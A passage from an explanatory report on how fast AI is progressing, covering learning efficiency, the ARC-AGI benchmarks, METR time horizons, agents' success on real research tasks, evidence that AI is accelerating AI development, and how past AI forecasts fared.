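or 115 terabytes, nearly twice the size of Llama 3's training text at four bytes a token. Most of what a child sees is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently. Vision therefore can't explain the whole difference for language, though it may matter more for knowledge of the physical world.

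The comparison also leaves out how much a model learns. A large model can write in dozens of languages, explain a tax code and debug a compiler, which no thirteen-year-old can do. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words. The best of these models learn a good deal of English grammar, so much of the extra text used to train a large model probably broadens what it can do. A trained model can also learn some new things very quickly, such as an invented word from a single sentence. A fairer test would give people and trained models the same unfamiliar task and measure how much experience each needs to learn it.

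### Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI tests

The software engineer François Chollet proposed such a test in a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence". He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form,

intelligence ≈ (skill acquired × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million games of chess against itself. A person who plays ten games a day for fifty years gets through about 180,000. AlphaZero became much stronger than any person, but by Chollet's measure it was a far less efficient learner.

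His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the areas inside closed green loops turn yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help, and the puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, shapes and numbers. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

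ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The player has to press keys or click on cells, see what happens, work out how to win and then do it. Using fewer actions earns a higher score, so blind trial and error does badly. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1%.

The table gives the latest results from ARC Prize.

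| Test-taker | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Easy for most adults | All puzzles solvable | All games solvable |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

"Solvable" means that each item has been solved by someone, not that everyone solved them all. Scores on the games jumped from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. DeepSeek's model shows that good results on the static puzzles don't guarantee good results on the games.

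ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken, counting only people who completed the level. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

Astra's score depended heavily on memory. Its best score was 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Although Astra used actions efficiently, that run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

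Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge, which a count of actions doesn't measure. A developer can generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on them, and the ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the first two tests, by accident or on purpose. When Gemini 3 reasoned about a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours, it used the correct colours although nobody had given it the code. If a model has been trained on thousands of similar games, its quick success on a new one is less impressive by Chollet's standard.

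ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are small and fully predictable, and each has a fixed aim. But Astra worked out unfamiliar rules from very little experience, so it is no longer reasonable to say, as it was in March, that models can't do this.

### Children as explorers

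Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, regards language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already found out. Children, by contrast, try to discover how the world works. They build theories of it and experiment when something doesn't fit. Because adults feed and protect them, they are free to try things that turn out to be useless.

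Gopnik's best-known experiments use a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. In 2014 she and her colleagues showed children and university students that one of these boxes needed two blocks together. Four- and five-year-olds then applied this unusual rule to new blocks more readily than the students, who tended to assume that a single block was enough. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did worse.

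Dupoux, LeCun and Malik also compare AI with toddlers in a March 2026 paper, described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. A toddler switches freely between watching other people and trying things out, while engineers decide when an AI system does each. The researchers propose a controller that would make this choice by monitoring the system's own signals.

ARC-AGI-3 is in effect a large set of blicket detectors, and the newest models explore them more efficiently than most adults. That is strong evidence against the view that language models can only pass on what people know. Agents explored less readily in the card game Earthborne Rangers, where players build a deck before they start. In July, Epoch AI found that agents kept choosing similar decks even though most of their playthroughs were for practice. Claude Opus 4.8 tried at most about a quarter as many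 kinds of deck as some older models.

Gopnik's argument is now strongest when applied to exploration without a score. Designers gave each ARC-AGI-3 game a hidden aim, and Epoch AI's agents knew there were 21 objectives to find. A child playing with a cardboard box is given no objectives and makes up the aim of the game.

### Learning from experience or from a longer prompt

In a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI is running out of useful human data and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people know. To go further, they argued, a system has to act, observe the consequences and learn from them. They pointed to DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. They wanted agents to learn this way over months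 or years, from signals such as a user's heart rate or an exam result as well as from people's ratings of the agents' answers.

Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that all learning is continual and that needing a special term for it shows how odd the field has become. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need updating. If he is right, no amount of training before release could remove the need to keep learning.

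He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network. He may be right, but his group developed the method for a different problem. Networks that train on thousands of tasks in a row gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Resetting units restores that ability, but it doesn't necessarily preserve old skills.

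Others think current methods will be enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert predicted that simply making systems larger and giving them more context would produce something indistinguishable from human learning (Transformer quotes all three). On this view, a model that can read a full record of what has happened in a job doesn't need to have its parameters updated.

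How far that goes depends partly on the length of the prompt. Suppose an employee reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens. A prompt of a million tokens then holds

1,000,000 / 40,000 = 25

working days. Beyond that, the agent has to summarise or search its records, and it may leave out something that turns out to matter. Developers can also train the next model on what the last one encountered, as long as customers allow it. The models would then improve from one release to the next, though a lesson learned in one office on Monday wouldn't be in the parameters on Tuesday.

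Agents should keep improving with practice if notes and long prompts are enough, and level off after a while if they aren't. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers as well as ten and found that the extra eight made little difference. It dropped the longer runs on 22 September 2026, so it has no such results for models released since then.

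## How fast AI is progressing on tests and in real work

Mitchell's 1985 judgement was about how fast AI was progressing as well as how far it had to go, and ordinary test scores are a poor guide to speed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to astronomy. GPT-3 got 43.9% of it right in 2020, and GPT-4 got 86.4% in 2023. Scores then levelled off around 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the exam no longer showed that the models were still improving.

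METR, which ran the NanoGPT experiment, avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people. The best models now complete software tasks roughly eight times as long as the best models could a year ago. Agents are also improving quickly at the work AI companies give them, but the tasks they reliably complete there are much shorter.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

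METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, repairing the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, takes about 30 hours. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

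Next, an agent attempts each task several times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The agent then has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

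The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

### From thirty seconds to a working week

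The table combines Lee's figure for GPT-3.5 with METR's estimates for later models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 30 seconds | – |
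| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours | – |
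| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Faisal gives 3.6 months as the latest figure. At that rate, the horizon becomes ten times as long in a year, compared with about 3.3 times as long if it doubles every seven months.

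Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old set, METR had found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and changing the tasks shortened it by a fifth. The newest figures are also much less certain than the older ones. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its abilities. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to about eight or twenty hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

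The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month off to do it. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated the measurements with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

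In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. This undermines the horizons more than their growth rate. If all of METR's testers took twice as long as typical programmers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the errors got proportionally larger as tasks got longer, which is possible because METR mostly guesses the times for the longest tasks.

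### What a constant failure rate would predict

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple reason why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a mistake at any step ruins the whole, and the agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of human work. If it has a 10% chance of failing per hour, it completes a one-hour task 90% of the time, a two-hour task 81% of the time and a seven-hour task slightly less than half the time. In general, an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability

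p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

To find the 80% horizon, set this to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h.

Under Ord's rule, an agent with a constant failure rate should have an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview are roughly 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.19, whereas the rule predicts an 80% horizon of more than five hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon is also shorter than the rule predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original estimates for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18.

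METR's choice of curve probably isn't the reason, since a logistic curve that matches Ord's at the 50% point, in both height and slope, gives a ratio of 0.37. The 16-hour figure might be too high. If the 80% figure for Mythos Preview is right and the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon would be 9.6 hours, and measurements in that range are uncertain enough to allow it. But that isn't enough of an explanation, because METR could measure GPT-5 much more precisely.

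More likely, tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 100 hours on half of all tasks and five hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each group, its overall 50% horizon would be about 16 hours and its 80% horizon about 3.4 hours, close to the figures for Mythos Preview. METR saw this kind of split in GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on most of these tasks.

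So length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. An agent that fails a long task may lack a particular skill the task requires, rather than the ability to work for a long time. A user who knows which kinds of task an agent can do might rely on it for longer jobs than its 80% horizon suggests.

For a user who doesn't know, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is right that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Even under Ord's rule, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them. It expects 99% horizons to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates.

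### The tasks researchers give to agents

AI companies have recently begun to publish data on how well agents do their researchers' everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed unaided 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

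These rates depended heavily on the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives some of the figures in the table.

| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
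| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Ord's rule fails here too. If the failure rate were constant, a task twice as long would be like two of the shorter tasks in a row, and the success rate would fall from 46% to 0.46², or 21%. The actual success rate for the longer tasks was 35%. At OpenAI, as in METR's tests, length matters less than the rule predicts, and the table suggests that the kind of task matters more than length.

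OpenAI's figures are estimates. In the September edition, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI excluded cases with unclear outcomes. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. These changes could inflate the trend, as researchers learn which tasks agents can handle, or understate it, as they try harder tasks when the agents improve.

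In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses these data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. This "80% horizon" is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores are much longer, at about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times). Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

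Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's chart as a description of office work, but the 80% level exaggerates the gap between the two. If 15% of requests are impossible as written, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a success curve like that of Mythos Preview, this alone would cut the 80% horizon by about four-fifths, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. Naam's correction is meant to remove this effect, but the result depends heavily on how many requests one assumes were faulty. It would help to know how often a capable colleague succeeds when given the same short message.

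At lower success rates, the agents' progress looks much faster. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours in October (35%) was higher than their rate on tasks of two to four hours in March (23%). If the mix of tasks stayed about the same, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate in this range more than doubled in seven months. That would be at least as fast as the trend METR first reported in 2025.

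### Why agents do better in tests

Even at a 50% success rate, the gap between tests and real work is large. The best models have a horizon of about 40 hours in METR's tests, but OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks their researchers give them. One reason is that METR times people who come to each task with little or no background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same program for years might finish up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. An eight-hour task in METR's collection could then take that person less than an hour, and a gap of 33 times would shrink to about three.

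The rest probably comes from how tidy the test tasks are. METR makes them self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. Agents rarely have to deal with other people or work with limited resources, and their mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when software checked it automatically. For example, a program can pass all its tests but be too badly organised for anyone to want to add it to the product.

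Training by reward probably widens the gap, because it is harder to apply where success depends on judgement, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested this kind of judgement in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But a year ago METR rated the best evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few judgement tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

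Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average score of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves would not have solved the problem.

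A 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is a good reason not to infer too much from an index. However, the gap comes from only one organisation's work, and the employee standard is demanding, so a model that misses it may still save an employee several hours.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI progress should speed up if AI helps to build AI. The best-known evidence that this has begun comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. In the main conclusions, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models, has risen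 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this result by growing its training computation faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. People still run the research, and staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

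Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the published version still states that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. The cuts therefore don't seem to have made the company look slower or safer.

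The remaining evidence is of mixed quality. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called such answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa had tried to infer the effect from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were adding each day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

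Higher spending is the main rival explanation for the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises METR as answering that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, AI building its own successors.) Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that answer.

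Two other things may make the doubling look larger than it was. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and METR itself says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The case that Anthropic's measured progress sped up is fairly strong, but the claim that AI caused four fifths of the speedup still rests on METR's judgement.

Other companies report less. iXBT gives the pace of OpenAI's leading models since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. By a rule of thumb that Naam describes, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. OpenAI's pace would then mean a doubling every

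12 / (16.4 / 5) ≈ 3.7 months,

and Epoch AI's a doubling every 4.3 months. These match METR's recent figures closely, though the index and the horizon both rely on tasks that software can score, so they could both be wrong about other work in the same way.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value their agents. When they were asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for the first phase of GPT-6 Astra's training credited every key idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. This small change is what one would expect if AI's share of the research were growing.

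Google's chart of its agents' performance on real tasks covers only one period, as Naam notes, so it can't show whether progress on those tasks has sped up.

### Why capable systems spread slowly

Faster progress in the laboratory may not bring equally fast change elsewhere. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of changing how people and organisations work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years.

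Companies also hesitate to rely on systems that sometimes fail. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that, for this reason, the Mythos Preview result alone is unlikely to persuade American companies to hand over control.

Some of that caution is simple economics. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours, an agent completes it half the time, and the employee needs two hours to check the agent's work. When the agent fails, the employee does the task alone. The average is

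2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 hours,

so the agent saves no time at all. At an 80% success rate the average falls to 2.8 hours, and if checking takes only half an hour it falls to 1.3. An improvement in reliability or in ease of checking can thus matter more to a company than a longer 50% horizon. Where a mistake could injure someone, the checks take longer, and regulators or insurers may insist on them.

The argument that slow adoption will hold AI back is weakest for AI companies, which adopt new agents almost immediately. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, and more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time. If AI is speeding up its own development, slow adoption in hospitals and banks won't slow that development much.

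Slow adoption is also poor evidence of what the systems can do. A hospital, for example, may reject an accurate program because nobody has settled who is liable for its errors. But users' caution doesn't explain every disappointing result. OpenAI's researchers have the newest agents, large budgets and strong reasons to delegate, yet the agents complete only a quarter of the work on the code that runs the company's models.

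## How past forecasts fared and what experts forecast now

People have been forecasting AI since at least 1950, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much progress. In the past few years, most have expected too little, at least in AI's performance on tests. Forecasters now disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

### Forecasts from 1950 to 1970

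Muehlhauser traced many early forecasts to their original sources. The table shows how some of the best known fared, along with Turing's forecast about the imitation game. Minsky's "generation" is counted as thirty years.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: a computer passes as human in at least 30% of five-minute games | 1950 | About 2000 | Met by 2025 |
| Simon: a computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Met in 1997 |
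| Simon: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Missed; a program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 |
| Simon: critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1957 | 1967 | Missed; no agreed date since |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Not met |
| Good: a machine as bright as a baby learns to design better machines, and science explodes | 1962 | 1978 | Not met |
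| Good: an "ultraintelligent machine", more probable than not | 1965 | 2000 | Not met |
| Minsky: the problem of AI is substantially solved within a generation | 1967 | About 1997 | Not met |

Computers took 40 years to win the chess title, four times as long as the 10 Simon expected. The imitation game took one and a half times as long as Turing expected. These ratios vary too much to be used to correct other forecasts. Multiplying Minsky's 30-year forecast by 1.5 moves its date to 2012, and multiplying it by four moves the date to 2087.

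In 1962, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years, which lengthened the predicted wait from 16 years to 24.

Muehlhauser points out that when Simon made his claim in 1960, he also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, so he may not have meant machines with human-level intelligence. This only partly excuses him, because a person can have a comparative advantage in work that a machine does better. If a machine does ten times as much filing as a person but only twice as much digging, it may be more efficient to leave the digging to the person. Simon could therefore expect people to keep their jobs and still believe that machines would be able to do all of them, which they could not in 1980.

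The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. His denial is credible, because a colleague also accused the reporter, Brad Darrach, of inventing quotations, and the article contains plain errors. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says that a robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

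Even the genuine forecasts make the researchers of the time look more confident than they were. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no dated forecasts, so later writers have mostly had optimists to quote. Claude Shannon, one of the four researchers behind the Dartmouth proposal, was more careful. He wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would probably require computers to have some notion of what a text meant, which might take time and significant innovation. He also expected nothing very spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, and both predictions proved correct.

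A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. Of those who said when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (figures rounded). Computers had not reached that level by 1992 or, by almost any standard, by 2022. Even Chen and colleagues, who think general intelligence has arrived, were writing about the models of early 2026. More than half of those who gave a date were therefore too optimistic, while the 42% who expected it to take more than 50 years could still be right.

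By 1985, when Mitchell called the goals long-range, experts had almost stopped giving dates. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Only three date from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. The collection is lopsided, because 41 of the forecasts come from either a close group of futurists in the 1990s or a single series of interviews, but Muehlhauser's reading of the histories supports the same conclusion. The excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems that companies could sell, and many senior researchers warned against that excitement. Mitchell's caution was close to ordinary expert opinion.

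### When forecasters began to expect too little

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers in the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and that date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Their expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, whereas Good's had grown by eight years in eight years.

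A revised forecast doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong, but some of the researchers' narrower forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 they expected machines to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and chatbots could do so by the end of 2022. They also expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots were still much slower by then.

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Less than two years later, Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd, who published his scorecard a month before that proof, had given only a 7% chance of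 such a result by the end of 2027.

Specialist forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. By 2025 the institute could score some of their forecasts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

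The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which gathers forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast years early. The jump was smaller than it looks, though. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

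Epoch AI helped review a survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. Their median answers were much closer. The table compares some of them with the other forecasts.

| Forecasters | Subject | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 survey participants | Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| 421 survey participants | Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
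| 421 survey participants | Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| 421 survey participants | Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| 421 survey participants | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
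| AI researchers, December 2024 | A major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |

Most of the 421 participants had at most a few years of experience in AI, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion in a year would have given only $19.2 billion.

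Todd says forecasts of this kind come out low partly because people tend to extend a trend in a straight line when the quantity is multiplying. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, a straight line leads to 20% after another year, while continued doubling leads to 40%. Shannon made the same point in 1963, when he wrote that this habit makes prophecies too conservative. The optimists of his day erred in the opposite direction, with a few impressive programs but no series of measurements to extrapolate.

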